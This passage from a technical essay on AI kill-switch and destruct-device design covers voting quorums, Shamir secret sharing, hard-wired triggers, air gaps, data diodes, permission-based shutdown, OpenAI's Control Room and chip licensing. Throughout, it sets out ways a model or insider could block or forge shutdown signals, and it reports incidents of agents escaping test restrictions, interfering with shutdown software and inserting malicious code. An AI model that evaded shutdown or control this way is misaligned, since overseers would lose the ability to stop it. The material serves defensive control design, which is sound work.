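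The right threshold depends partly on how bad a false firing would be compared with a missed emergency. Suppose the key-holders face one false alarm a day and one real emergency in ten years. Over those ten years, raising the threshold from three votes to four would prevent about 0.12 false firings and add about 0.0026 missed emergencies. That is worthwhile if a false firing is more than about a fiftieth as bad as a missed emergency. Raising it from four votes to five would prevent only about 0.0012 more false firings and add 0.023 missed emergencies. That would be worthwhile only if a false firing were at least 18 times as bad as a missed emergency, which is hard to believe if the emergency is serious enough to justify destroying a data centre.

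So the threshold should rise, but not by much. With seven key-holders, two or three votes for a pause and four for destruction look better than either Guillotine's flat three or a jump to five. The exact numbers depend on made-up probabilities, but in general each extra vote reduces the risk of false firing by less than the previous one did and increases the risk of failure to fire by more.

Some operators may prefer to keep the threshold at three and require two votes, one to cut the network and another, some minutes later, to destroy the site. The interval gives people time to notice a mistake, but it doesn't protect against three conspirators, because they would approve both steps.

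### Always and never

American nuclear weapons have to meet a similar pair of demands. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's handbook on the arsenal, requires that a weapon always detonate on its intended target when the President authorises it and never detonate otherwise. Insiders call this the always/never rule.

The Department sets numerical limits for "never". Before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident. The chapter's only requirement for "always" is high reliability. It also treats the two as different engineering problems, since reliability depends on what must work and safety on how things fail.

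Several controls prevent deliberate unauthorized use as well as accidents. A permissive action link is a device in or on a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming or launching it without the right code. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997) explains that two different codes must be entered at the same time or close together, so no single person can arm the weapon. Early types used four-digit codes, and the latest type listed uses twelve digits. Many of these devices lock after a limited number of wrong attempts.

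The two-person rule covers access to the weapon. Whenever anyone has authorised access, at least two certified people must be present, and each must understand the task and be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised action. A guard who doesn't understand the technician's work would not count as the second person. The same standard would suit the room that houses a destruct device's actuator.

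Most of these controls block an action, but a kill switch must also guarantee that one happens. Locking after a few wrong codes is a sensible precaution on a weapon, because a locked weapon is safe. On a self-destruct device, an insider could use the same feature to block a firing by deliberately entering wrong codes. Copying permissive action links closely would therefore protect very well against false firing, but would add a new way to stop the device from firing when it should.

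The same problem arises with delay. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a safety manual, says use control should allow authorised use and "prevent or delay" unauthorised use. Delaying a thief gives the guards time to retake a stolen weapon. But if someone is copying a model's weights, a delay in firing the destruct device gives the thief more time to copy them.

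Some American weapons also have a command disablement system, which is closer to a kill switch. The Department of Defense notes that a person has to activate it. It then disables essential components without an explosion, leaving the warhead inoperable. If it fails, a thief still has to get past the code lock and the guards. An AI company might use its destruct device only after every other measure had failed, so that device needs to be more dependable.

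### Disarming it for maintenance

Staff have to disarm the device before they test its actuator or change its battery. If one technician can disarm it alone, that technician can block a firing, however many people the firing rule involves. Disarming therefore needs its own quorum.

Under a k-of-n firing rule, someone who wants to prevent a firing can either get n − k + 1 key-holders to refuse or get enough people to approve a disarming. They will choose whichever is easier, so a disarming quorum smaller than n − k + 1 weakens the design. A larger one adds no protection, because they can still get key-holders to refuse. The natural choice is therefore n − k + 1, which is two people under a 2-of-3 rule and five under a 3-of-7 rule. Mickens and colleagues also require five people to relax a model's restrictions.

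With those numbers, any group large enough to fire the device must share at least one member with any group large enough to disarm it, so one group can't try to fire it while another tries to disarm it without somebody knowing about both.

Entrust's *Security Worlds*, a manual for another make of hardware security module, similarly recommends that the total number of smart cards be less than twice the quorum, as in 3-of-5 or 5-of-9. Anyone holding a full quorum then knows that the remaining cards can't form another. A 3-of-7 firing rule doesn't follow this recommendation, since seven people can form two separate trios. That does little harm, because a second trio can't destroy a model that the first has already destroyed. A second quorum would matter more for disarming, but a 5-of-7 rule makes one impossible.

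Ordinary equipment can support such a scheme. Entrust's administrator cards can authorise several actions, each with its own quorum. A company could use one set of cards with different thresholds for pausing, destroying and disarming.

Gathering five people to approve a battery change is a nuisance, but maintenance can wait until they are available. The greater danger is that key-holders who approve a disarming every month stop reading the requests. Giving each approval an expiry time would limit the harm from a careless one, because work that overran would need a new vote. The device shouldn't re-arm automatically at expiry, since a technician might still have a hand in the cable cutter, so someone has to confirm first that the area is clear. If nobody confirms in time, every key-holder should get an alert. Otherwise, one technician could keep the device disarmed by never confirming.

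Cancelling a firing already under way needs the same quorum as disarming, because a person who could cancel a firing alone could also block it alone. Key erasure would be too quick to cancel anyway.

### How a lock counts people

Ordinary padlocks can enforce a quorum, but the scheme quickly becomes impractical. Shamir starts from a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

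For 2-of-3, the same method takes only three locks and two keys per person. Each person lacks the key to a different lock, so nobody can open all three alone, but any two people can together. This is a viable option for a manual trigger because it involves no software and anyone can see how it works. A 3-of-7 rule, however, would require 21 locks and 15 keys per person.

Shamir's alternative, now called secret sharing, splits a number among n people so that any k of them can recover it. For a 2-of-3 rule, it uses the fact that two points determine a straight line:

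1. The secret is a number, say 42. The person setting up the scheme picks a second number at random, say 23.
2. These define a line that starts at 42 and rises by 23 at each step. Its heights at steps one, two and three are 65, 88 and 111, and each key-holder receives one of these along with its step number.
3. Suppose the first and third key-holders meet. Their numbers differ by 46 over two steps, so the line rises by 23 per step.
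4. Going back one step from 65 gives 42, the secret.

A single key-holder knows only one point, and lines through that point can start anywhere, so they can't work out the secret. Real systems use the same procedure with remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes every possible secret equally likely to someone with too few shares. A quorum of three uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine, and larger quorums use curves that take correspondingly more points.

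The method also makes staff changes easier. The company can issue a new set of shares for the same secret, so that an intruder can't combine an old share with a new one. It can also give important people more shares. In Shamir's example, signing a company's cheques takes three shares, and the president has three. On a destruct device, that arrangement would let one person fire it alone.

A hardware security module can require a quorum before it allows an action. With the Thales equipment, the owner splits an authentication secret among physical tokens during setup and specifies how many are needed. When someone later requests the protected action, the module prompts for the tokens one by one and checks that each share belongs to the right secret and hasn't already been presented. If it receives enough valid shares, it rebuilds the secret and allows the action, which for a destruct device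 would be erasing the wrapping key. Entrust advises against requiring every card, since an error on one would then make the whole set useless.

The equipment that combines the shares must also be trustworthy. In an earlier version of Thales's product, a separate key-entry device counted the shares, and the module received only the finished secret. A tampered device could have stored the secret during a drill and let one person use it later. Shamir's cheque-signing machine has a similar weakness. It contains no secrets when idle, so it doesn't matter who inspects it, but someone could alter it to keep the key it is supposed to destroy after each use. The authorisation code for a destruct device should therefore change after every drill.

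An operator could instead split the model's decryption key among the key-holders and keep no complete copy once the model is running. The key-holders could then destroy the stored model by destroying enough of their shares, which is how the IACR's trustee accidentally destroyed the election result. Under a 2-of-3 rule, two people would have to destroy their shares. This method needs no special hardware, but nobody can confirm that it has worked. As Shamir points out, a share is gone only when its holder has made it inaccessible even to himself, and a key-holder who secretly kept a copy would look the same as one who hadn't.

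Both methods count shares rather than people. If one key-holder lends another key-holder his token and passcode before going on holiday, the borrower can fire a 2-of-3 device alone, and the module will record a valid quorum.

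## How is the trigger kept out of reach of the network and of the AI system?

Once enough key-holders have approved a firing, their decision must reach the actuator by a path that contains nothing the AI system can write to.

"Write to" includes indirect control. If a model can change a settings file, and the server that operates a breaker reads that file, the model can write to the breaker. An engineer can check a design by listing everything that could change how the actuator behaves, then everything that could change those things, and so on. The list should not include the model or any computer it could plausibly take over.

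Many red buttons would fail this check. Suppose a company mounts one on its control-room wall and connects it to a computer, where a program checks several times a second whether anyone is pressing it. If someone is, the program sends a message over the office network to a server, which switches off the power equipment. Everything after the button press depends on software, so anyone who can alter the program can make it ignore the button or make the screen report a shutdown that never took place. They can also send the message themselves, which would cause a false firing on a destruct device. In published tests, AI models have interfered with software intended to shut them down.

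The usual way to switch off a server from a distance has a similar weakness. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), describes the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on each server's main board. Administrators use it to monitor the server, restart it or cut its power over a dedicated management network. It works whatever the main operating system is doing, so it is useful against a model that has taken over that system. But Guo and Tomlinson also list known security problems with these controllers, including leaked credentials, insecure interfaces that allow full remote access, and ways of crossing from the controller into the server. The management network is a sensible first way to stop a job but a poor basis for a destruct device, because whoever takes over the network can block the shutdown or turn the servers back on.

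### From the keys to the breaker

For a 2-of-3 rule, a hard-wired trigger could work like this:

1. Each of the three key-holders has a key switch in a different room. A spring turns the switch off when its key-holder lets go.
2. Every switch has two pairs of electrical contacts, which close when the key turns. An electrician wires them into three branches: one through the first and second switches, one through the second and third, and one through the first and third. Current flows along a branch only if both its switches are on, so any two keys complete the circuit and one key never does.
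3. Turning the first key starts a ten-second timer. If nobody turns a second key in that time, the timer disconnects the circuit until all the keys are back in the off position.
4. When two keys are on together, current flows to a relay in the data hall through a cable that serves no other purpose and runs in its own steel pipe.
5. The relay is an electromagnet that closes a set of heavier contacts. They connect a local battery to the circuit that erases the wrapping key and, two seconds later, to the coils that open the breakers.
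6. The relay and the breakers stay in their new positions until somebody resets them by hand.

Without the timer, an insider could wedge his key in the "on" position and walk away, and either of the other two key-holders could then fire the device alone.

The springs make it easier to keep one person from using two keys. If the switches stayed on when released, somebody with two keys could turn one and run to the other. At 5 metres per second he would cover 50 metres before the timer ran out, so the switches would have to be further apart than that or have locked doors between them. With springs, he has to hold both keys at once, so the switches only need to be further apart than his arms can span, unless he rigs up a tool to hold one of the keys. Putting the switches in separate rooms, with a second person in each, makes it harder to use such a tool unnoticed.

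This wiring doesn't extend well to large groups. A 3-of-7 rule wired this way needs 35 branches, and each key switch needs 15 pairs of contacts. A 4-of-7 rule also needs 35 branches, but each switch needs 20 pairs. A hardware security module is a more practical way to count that many votes. But it is a computer, so it should only count votes and operate the relay, and it should have no network connection.

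The module that guards the wrapping key can't be isolated as fully, because servers send it a request every time they start the model. A model that controlled one of those servers could send the module anything, including a malformed request that freezes its software. The command to erase should therefore arrive through a separate electrical input that works even when the software has crashed. One way is to hold the wrapping key in memory that loses its contents without power, and have the relay disconnect both the memory's main supply and its battery.

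Buyers also need to check whether simple-looking parts contain processors or network connections. Many modern safety relays contain microprocessors, and many large breakers come with network modules that let building staff open and close them remotely. A remote command to reclose the breakers would undo half of the firing. The operator can leave out the network module and the motor that recloses the breaker, but someone must then go to the panel after every test to reclose the breaker by hand.

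The key-holders also need confirmation that the device has worked. An extra contact on each breaker can light a lamp in the control room through its own wire. A status page that relies on the servers would be much less trustworthy, because the servers themselves may be compromised.

The same rule applies to any sensor that can fire the device automatically. A model can't turn a key, but it can affect how hard its accelerators work and therefore how hot they get, so it may be able to fire a device that is triggered by a temperature sensor.

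### If somebody cuts the cable

The circuit above is "energise to trip", meaning current has to flow for the device to fire. If a builder cuts the cable, the device can no longer fire, and nobody finds out until the next test or emergency.

In a "de-energise to trip" circuit, by contrast, current flows all the time to hold the breakers closed, and the key-holders stop the machines by interrupting it. A cut wire, a loose terminal or a dead power supply also interrupts it, so most faults in the circuit cause a stop instead of preventing one. Many nuclear reactors use this principle, where electromagnets hold the control rods above the core and the rods fall in if the power fails. Manufacturers sell breakers with either kind of release. The 2-of-3 wiring stays the same, except that its contacts open when a key turns. One of the three branches stays complete until a second key is turned, which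 breaks the last connection.

Designers like this arrangement where stopping is safe, but they hesitate to use it for anything irreversible. If an accidental fault interrupted the circuit once every 20 years on average, it would cause 0.5 false firings per decade. In the earlier example, with one false alarm a day, mistaken votes in a 4-of-7 quorum would cause only about 0.001 false firings per decade. The wiring would be several hundred times as likely as the key-holders to destroy the data centre by mistake, and adding more key-holders wouldn't reduce the risk from the wiring.

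The natural compromise is to use different circuits for different actions. Cutting the network and the power can be de-energise to trip, since staff can restore both. Erasing the key and destroying the equipment should be energise to trip, with continuous monitoring of the cable. Fire-alarm engineers monitor cables with a resistor at the far end of the line. With a 24-volt supply and a 10,000-ohm resistor, a constant current of 2.4 milliamps flows, too weak to operate an ordinary relay. If the current drops to zero, the cable is broken, and if it rises sharply, two wires are probably touching. Either change sounds an alarm without destroying anything.

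A saboteur could still cut the cable to save the stored model from erasure. Cutting it would set off the alarm, and cutting the other circuit as well would shut down the machines, but the wrapping key would survive until somebody repaired the line. With a second cable along a different route, he would have to find and cut both. A trigger beside the actuator would also help, provided it required the same quorum.

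### Emergency stops and two-hand controls

Factories have used hard-wired stops for decades, and two international standards describe how to build them. Both standards cover problems that a destruct trigger shares, although neither was written with AI in mind.

ISO 13850 (2015) covers emergency stops, such as the red buttons on yellow backgrounds that most industrial machines have. An emergency stop must be available at all times and override every other command. Pressing the button forces its contacts apart mechanically, so they open even if they have stuck. The button then stays in. Releasing it must not restart the machine, which needs a separate command to start again.

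Most of this suits a destruct trigger, but ISO 13850 also requires that one person can trigger the stop with a single action. A two-person device can't comply, and labelling it as an emergency stop would be dangerous. If a technician is getting an electric shock, the nearest colleague needs a button that works without anyone else's approval. A data hall may therefore also need an ordinary emergency stop, which cuts the power but doesn't erase the wrapping key. This is another reason to give the module holding the key its own battery, since without one every emergency stop or long power cut would destroy the model.

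ISO 13851 (2019) covers two-hand controls, which keep a worker's hands away from machines such as presses by making him use both hands to run them. With the strictest type, he has to press both buttons within half a second of each other, and the machine stops when he releases either. He must release both before he can start again, so taping one button down doesn't work. According to the standard, keeping the buttons at least 260 millimetres apart stops him from spanning them with one hand, and 550 millimetres stops him from using the hand and elbow of the same arm.

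A two-person trigger needs similar protection against wedged switches and against one person reaching both switches, but at the scale of a building. Half a second is too short for people in different rooms to coordinate by telephone, and a window of several seconds weakens the protection only slightly. Unlike a press, which should stop when the worker releases the buttons, a destruct device should finish firing once it has started, because a partial firing might leave the key intact and the machines running.

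### The attack on a safety system

In 2017, attackers got into the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The system used Triconex controllers, made by Schneider Electric. These computers are separate from the ones that run the plant. They monitor readings such as pressure and temperature and shut the process down if it becomes dangerous. They closely resemble a kill switch because they are supposed to work when the ordinary controls have failed.

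The security company FireEye, whose Mandiant division investigated, published its findings that December. The attackers had gained remote access to a workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers, and tried to reprogram the controllers with malware that FireEye named TRITON. Some controllers detected an inconsistency and went into their safe state, which shut the plant down and led the owner to investigate. FireEye thought the attackers had probably caused the shutdown by accident while preparing to do physical damage.

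The controllers had a physical key switch, with one position for running and another for programming. Staff had left it in the programming position. US government analysts later found that the malware, once installed, could operate with the key in any position. The controller's software determined what turning the key did, as in the example of the red button.

The plant's safety controllers were separate computers with their own job, but people could reach them through a network that also connected to other systems. A destruct device on a dedicated computer would have the same weakness if engineers could update it remotely. Hard-wired relays avoid this problem because changing what they do requires a screwdriver and physical access to the cabinet.

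TRITON also provides some evidence for the fail-safe approach. When the controllers detected a fault, they shut down the plant, which probably prevented worse harm. But shutting down was the right response only because the plant could be restarted. If the safe state had been irreversible, the attackers' mistake would have destroyed what the controllers were meant to protect.

### Which side of the gap is the AI on?

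The draft SL5 standard calls for an air gap, meaning no network connection, between the network where a company develops its most sensitive models and every outside network. Within the air-gapped network, weight enclaves further isolate the machines that handle the weights directly.

Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave, with anything larger leaving on encrypted storage devices. The limit would give the key-holders more time to decide. At 1 megabit per second, for example, the 2-terabyte model from earlier would take 185 days to leak out, instead of 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. Each enclave also has to be in a single building, so one destruct device could cover all of it.

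However, the AI system is inside this air gap. The gap keeps foreign intelligence services out and the weights in, but it doesn't separate the model from other equipment on the same network. In the draft, AI models even run research experiments on the wider internal network, though in confined environments. A trigger connected to that network would be cut off from the internet but still within reach of the system it was supposed to stop, so it needs a second air gap of its own. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their first version contains no measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI, although they expect many of their defences against hostile states to help.

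The internal network may also be very large, with offices and data centres in different cities joined by encrypted links. A person at a compromised office would already be inside it, and the draft leaves open whether long-distance links can be made secure enough against a state.

Even a complete air gap only rules out a network connection. There are several other ways across:

- **Maintenance laptops.** Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, so technicians are constantly bringing in diagnostic equipment. If a technician plugs the same laptop into a server in the morning and the trigger's controller in the afternoon, it connects the two.
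- **Removable media.** Data has to get into an isolated network somehow. The draft SL5 standard would hold incoming data in a separate area until software and people have checked it, but concedes that the best available checks are inadequate against sophisticated attackers.
- **The supply chain.** A part can arrive with a hidden fault or radio already inside. Guo and Tomlinson describe the supply chain for AI hardware as concentrated and poorly secured, and add that malicious firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a device, can survive a replacement disk.
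- **Building-management systems.** These control cooling and sometimes breakers and doors, and outside contractors often have remote access to them. Anyone who can reclose a breaker through the building's controls doesn't need to touch the trigger.
- **Backup power.** The trigger also has to cut off the generators and battery units, and many of these report their condition over a network that an intruder could use to reach them.

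The last two are easy to overlook because different people look after them. Guo and Tomlinson's draft leaves out the systems that manage power and cooling, which a separate project will cover. A company that divides its security work in the same way could isolate the trigger well but still let a contractor operate its breakers remotely.

The supply-chain problem is milder for the trigger than for the servers because a key switch, a length of cable and a simple relay have few places to hide anything, and an electrician can check them with a meter. Adding parts such as a display, a log or a fingerprint reader creates more hiding places and makes the trigger harder to check.

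### Agents that got out

There is now good evidence that AI systems can leave enclosures their operators believed were secure. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* (2026), a news summary from a British accountancy body, reports that in July 2026 agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model broke free of their restrictions and hacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities.

The incident is evidence that operators can be wrong about how isolated a system is. It doesn't show that a model can cross a true air gap, because the agents reached another company's computers over the internet, so some connection must have existed. If a specialist company misjudged the boundaries of a test it had designed to measure hacking ability, a destruct device shouldn't depend on somebody's belief that the trigger's network and the model's network are separate. An inspector should be able to check this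 by following the cable from end to end.

A second kind of incident involves the supply chain. The later August edition of ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute identified agents that took part in harmful activity during testing, including attempts to insert malicious code into an open software project. Such code could enter an isolated network in an ordinary update, even if the agent never had a connection to the machines there, but the code could not alter a relay.

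### Links that only go one way

The key-holders need information from the data hall to decide whether to fire, and every cable that carries it is a possible route back in. A data diode blocks that route by letting data through in one direction only. A typical one has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other. The receiving end has no light source, so nothing can travel back along the fibre, whatever software either side is running.

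One-way links are inconvenient because most network software relies on replies. When one computer sends a file to another, the receiver normally confirms each part and requests any that are missing. A diode blocks these replies, so the sender has to transmit the data several times or add enough redundancy for the receiver to repair the gaps. Either way, the sender gets no confirmation that the file arrived.

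RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes using diodes throughout a data centre designed to run trained models and protect them from the most capable states. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses mathematical proof to verify the rules for passing data between them. RAND thinks it could be built now with proven technology, but accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access would make it unsuitable for many purposes. It recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

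In the slide deck *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026), a RAND researcher and a systems-safety consultant, similarly choose fixed software, no networking, restricted physical inputs and service that may be delayed or intermittent. They also see limited benefit in adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre. If they are right, it would be better to install the trigger's separate cables and breakers during construction than to add them to an existing building.

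They want as few people on site as possible, because every person in the building is a potential thief or saboteur. That is awkward for a manual fail-safe with several key switches, which needs several people close enough to use them day and night. The key-holders could sit in a separate building nearby, connected to the data hall by a private cable. This would keep them away from the machines, but the longer cable would be easier to attack.

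The diode on a destruct device should let monitoring data flow only from the hall to the key-holders, so that an intruder who took over the monitoring screens couldn't use that link to reach the hall. *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) proposes the opposite direction for an isolated AI terminal, which receives data by broadcast and has no way to send anything back. Srinivasan and Vasu have applied for a patent on parts of the design. A receive-only link stops a model from sending its weights out through that link, but it still lets harmful instructions in.

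A diode that carries data out of the hall doesn't ensure that the data is true. The model may be able to write to the logs that the key-holders read on their screens, and it could use this connection to persuade them. No wiring can remove the connection, because the key-holders need information about the model to judge when to stop it. It would help to give them readings that the model can't easily falsify, such as those from an electrical meter on the power feed or a counter on the outgoing fibre, each wired directly to a dial in the control room.

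Commercial AI services can't rely on a single diode, because questions have to go in and answers have to come out. Two diodes facing opposite ways would allow this, but together they give the model a two-way channel again, though each half is easier to inspect and limit than an ordinary connection. The trigger's own circuit doesn't need to carry questions or answers, only the command to fire and a signal that the firing has worked.

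### Guillotine's control console

Guillotine isolates its trigger mainly by building separate electrical connections into the hardware. The model runs on its own processors, and the supervising software runs on others with their own memory. Administrators use a control console that communicates with the supervising processors over dedicated buses (sets of wires that carry data between components). The model's processors aren't physically connected to these buses, so even a model that is very good at hacking can't send anything directly to the console.

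The console loads the supervising software, specifies which model that software should run, receives alarms from it, and operates the kill switches that disconnect, damage or destroy the installation. The console also exchanges regular signals, called heartbeats, with the supervising processors, and the system goes offline if these signals stop.

Part of this design breaks the rule at the start of this section, if that rule is applied strictly. The model can't reach the console directly, but to use a disk, a network or an accelerator, it has to write a request into memory it shares with the supervising processors. A supervising processor, which is also connected to the console, then reads the request. A mistake in how that processor handles requests could let the model take it over and then attack the console, the computer between the administrators and the actuators.

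Mickens and colleagues keep the supervising software small and want a mathematical proof that it is free of common errors. The hardware limits how often the model can interrupt a supervising processor, so the model can't overwhelm it with requests. A rule also bars the supervising software from loosening restrictions by itself. Together, these measures would make an attack much harder, but the rule protects the kill switches only as long as the console is working properly.

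The administrators could deal with most of the remaining risk by keeping the console for everyday changes, such as extra logging, and wiring a separate set of key switches directly to the kill switches. They could then cut the power even if the console froze or showed false information. However, they would lose the convenience of controlling everything from one place and would have two sets of equipment to maintain.

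The wiring must also stay dedicated to the trigger. Mickens and colleagues want inspectors to check that nobody has tampered with the existing hardware or added anything new. They worry that a model might persuade a technician to install something. A network adapter added to the trigger circuit so that someone could check its status from home would do as much damage as a deliberate attack.

### What the NCSC advises

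In August 2026, the UK's cyber security agency published interim advice for organisations that build or operate AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that these organisations should be able to halt agents immediately, if necessary by restricting the agents' network access and their communications with the infrastructure that runs the model. The agency also warns that agents may discover weaknesses in the technical controls on them, and recommends blocking network connections by default where possible. Formal guidance will replace the interim advice.

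Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), had already said in response to the recent incidents that detection after the fact would not be enough on its own. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports the agency's advice to always be able to "pull the plug". It also quotes Harshil Parikh of the software security company Checkmarx, who says that someone has to be able to stop an agent "without a meeting".

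A two-person destruct device doesn't by itself allow action without a meeting, because two key-holders must still agree, even if that takes only ten seconds. The obvious solution is to let any one key-holder operate the network cut-off that comes before the device fires. A careless or malicious key-holder could then interrupt the service, but only briefly.

The warning about weaknesses in technical controls applies to the cut-off as much as to the destruct trigger. If the cut-off is a command in the software that runs the agents, a capable agent may find a way around it. A relay that disconnects the outgoing fibres takes longer to install but is harder to defeat. The relay should have its own cable and power supply, so that a fault in the cut-off circuit, which people use every month, can't disable the destruct trigger.

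## Should the hardware stop on command, or when permission to run lapses?

In a command design, the machines run until people send a stop signal. In a permission design, they run only while people keep renewing their permission, and shut down if the renewals stop. Engineers call this a dead-man design, after the handle that a train driver must hold down to keep the brakes off. A breaker can work either way, opening when a current arrives or when a current stops.

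### Blocking and forging

In a command design, a thief who wants to keep the machines running against the key-holders' wishes has to block the stop signal. In a permission design, he has to forge permission, because blocking messages would make it lapse and stop the machines. A saboteur who wants the machines to stop has to forge the stop signal in a command design or block permission in a permission design.

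| Design | To keep the machines running | To stop them wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Block the stop signal | Forge a stop signal |
| Permission | Forge permission | Block permission |

Blocking a message is usually much easier than forging one. An attacker can block a message by cutting the cable that carries it, but forging a digitally signed message takes the signer's private key or a flaw in the equipment that checks signatures. An attacker can therefore easily keep hardware running if it stops only on command, or shut it down if it needs renewed permission to run. A shutdown matters less if staff can restart the machines.

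A permission design also relaxes the rule that the AI system must not be able to write to any part of the signal path. A signed permission can safely pass through a server that the model has taken over, because deleting the permission would only stop the model and altering it would invalidate the signature. The signing equipment must still be out of the model's reach, and the model can still try to persuade the people who sign.

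A command to stop can be blocked even when the switch is inside the chip. In *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis, Forzani (2026) designed a circuit that watches data on its way to a GPU's memory for a 64-byte message from a trusted outside monitor. The circuit checks the message against a secret key and a counter that rejects repeats, then disables or slows the chip. The check takes about 1,376 clock cycles, roughly a microsecond. No software can bypass the circuit, but the message still has to reach it. Forzani tried disguising the message as ordinary sentences that only a language model could decode, but statistical tests could pick those sentences out, so software that screens incoming text could drop them.

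The problem is worse if nobody knows where the chip is. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* uses a permission design because an "off" signal cannot reliably reach chips that are shielded, disconnected from the internet and in unknown places.

### Heartbeats in both directions

The simplest permission is a heartbeat, like the regular signals that pass between Guillotine's control console and its supervising processors. If either side stops receiving them, the system goes to the offline level, and staff can reverse this change.

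Heartbeats in each direction help detect a different fault. If the console's heartbeats stop, the administrators may have lost control of the system. If the supervising processors' heartbeats stop, the software that monitors the model may have crashed, or the model may have disabled it.

Mickens and colleagues do not specify how often the heartbeats should come or how many the system may miss. If heartbeats came every second and the system tolerated two missed ones, it would go offline about three seconds after the last one arrived. A shorter timeout would stop the model sooner but would also cause more shutdowns from brief glitches.

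The console normally operates the switches that disconnect the cables, so something else has to disconnect them if the console fails. One solution is a timer relay beside the breakers that opens them unless a pulse resets it every few seconds. If the pulses stop, the shutdown happens without anyone sending a command.

A heartbeat that a computer sends automatically shows only that the computer is working. If an intruder locked all seven administrators out of the control room, the console would keep sending heartbeats. A missing heartbeat can mean that people have withdrawn their permission only if people have to act each time the permission is renewed.

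### OpenAI's Control Room

Control Room, which OpenAI announced in November 2026, combines the two designs. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the sequence:

1. A researcher starts a job, such as an evaluation. The job's code registers with Control Room, which links it to an approved safety case (a documented argument that the work is safe to run) and returns a job ID.
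2. When the job needs output from a model, it sends a request and its ID to an inference engine, the software that runs the model on GPUs.
3. Before fulfilling the request, the engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission.
4. If it does, the engine generates the output and returns it to the job.
5. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system tells Control Room to mark its ID as stopped.
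6. At the next check, Control Room denies permission and the engine refuses the request.

The job's own code keeps running but gets no more output from the model. OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because its research teams write many different jobs, which change often and may contain bugs. The inference code has relatively few versions to protect, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.

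Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the system caches recent answers and reuses them briefly to cope with the volume of requests. A cached answer is in effect a very short licence. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero, but without a cache, even a momentary loss of contact with Control Room would block requests.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* reports that if Control Room breaks down or somebody disables it, the engines reject all requests until it is working again. The engines therefore follow a permission design. Human control over a job still follows a command design, because Control Room keeps approving the job until someone tells it to stop, so an attacker can keep the job running by blocking that instruction.

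Control Room is software and doesn't destroy anything. It has no effect on an engine that skips the check, so OpenAI runs continuous automated searches for such engines. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent test of the system. TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reports that Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, has said future AI infrastructure will need kill switches in the hardware itself.

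An incident two months before the announcement shows the weakness of relying on a command. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research agents reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its network restrictions. A monitor raised an alert after about 12 minutes, and a human reviewer acknowledged it about three minutes later, but the run continued for roughly two and a half hours after the alert. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that the run had not stopped automatically as expected, which caused confusion about whether it should have been stopped.

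If that run had needed a person's approval every half hour, the same confusion would probably have stopped it. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for checking an alarm also makes pausing the default, but somebody still has to do it.

### Licences in firmware

Operating licences apply the permission design to individual chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, January 2024) proposed them, along with ways for users to prove claims about what their chips were doing.

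That April, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) described a minimal version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. Each licence is a small signed file that identifies one chip and contains a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles. The paper's example allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles per second would use in just under eight days.

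When the chip starts, it checks that the licence is for that chip, that the regulator's signature is genuine and that the serial number is higher than any it has already used. It records the number, counts down the licence's allowance as it works, and halts at zero unless it has another licence. O'Gara and colleagues describe a milder option in which the chip continues at reduced capacity.

The serial number is supposed to prevent replay, the reuse of an old licence. But if an owner can restore the chip's memory to an earlier state, the chip will accept the old licence as new. Owners could also stockpile licences and keep running their chips for months after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that the regulator require proof that an owner has used the previous licences before issuing more.

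Petrie estimated that a firmware-only proof of concept would take about three months to develop, and that Nvidia's H100 probably already had the necessary security features. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which also recommends firmware licensing, concedes that licensing isn't meant to provide perfect security. It would reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, which is useful for export controls but too weak for a last line of defence.

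Later work moved towards dedicated hardware. In August 2024, *Interim Report*, by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, proposed adding "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" to accelerators to support international governance of AI. Petrie's embedded off-switch followed in 2025.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

A firmware lock can have a single weak point. The embedded off-switch is meant to avoid this by using thousands of security blocks. Each block is a small circuit that controls a simple but essential operation, such as addition or routing data, and prevents it from running without permission.

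When the chip powers on, each block has an allowance of zero. The block generates a nonce, a single-use random number, and the chip sends it to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce with a private key. The block checks the signature against a public key built permanently into its circuitry and adds to its allowance, which falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops working until it receives another licence.

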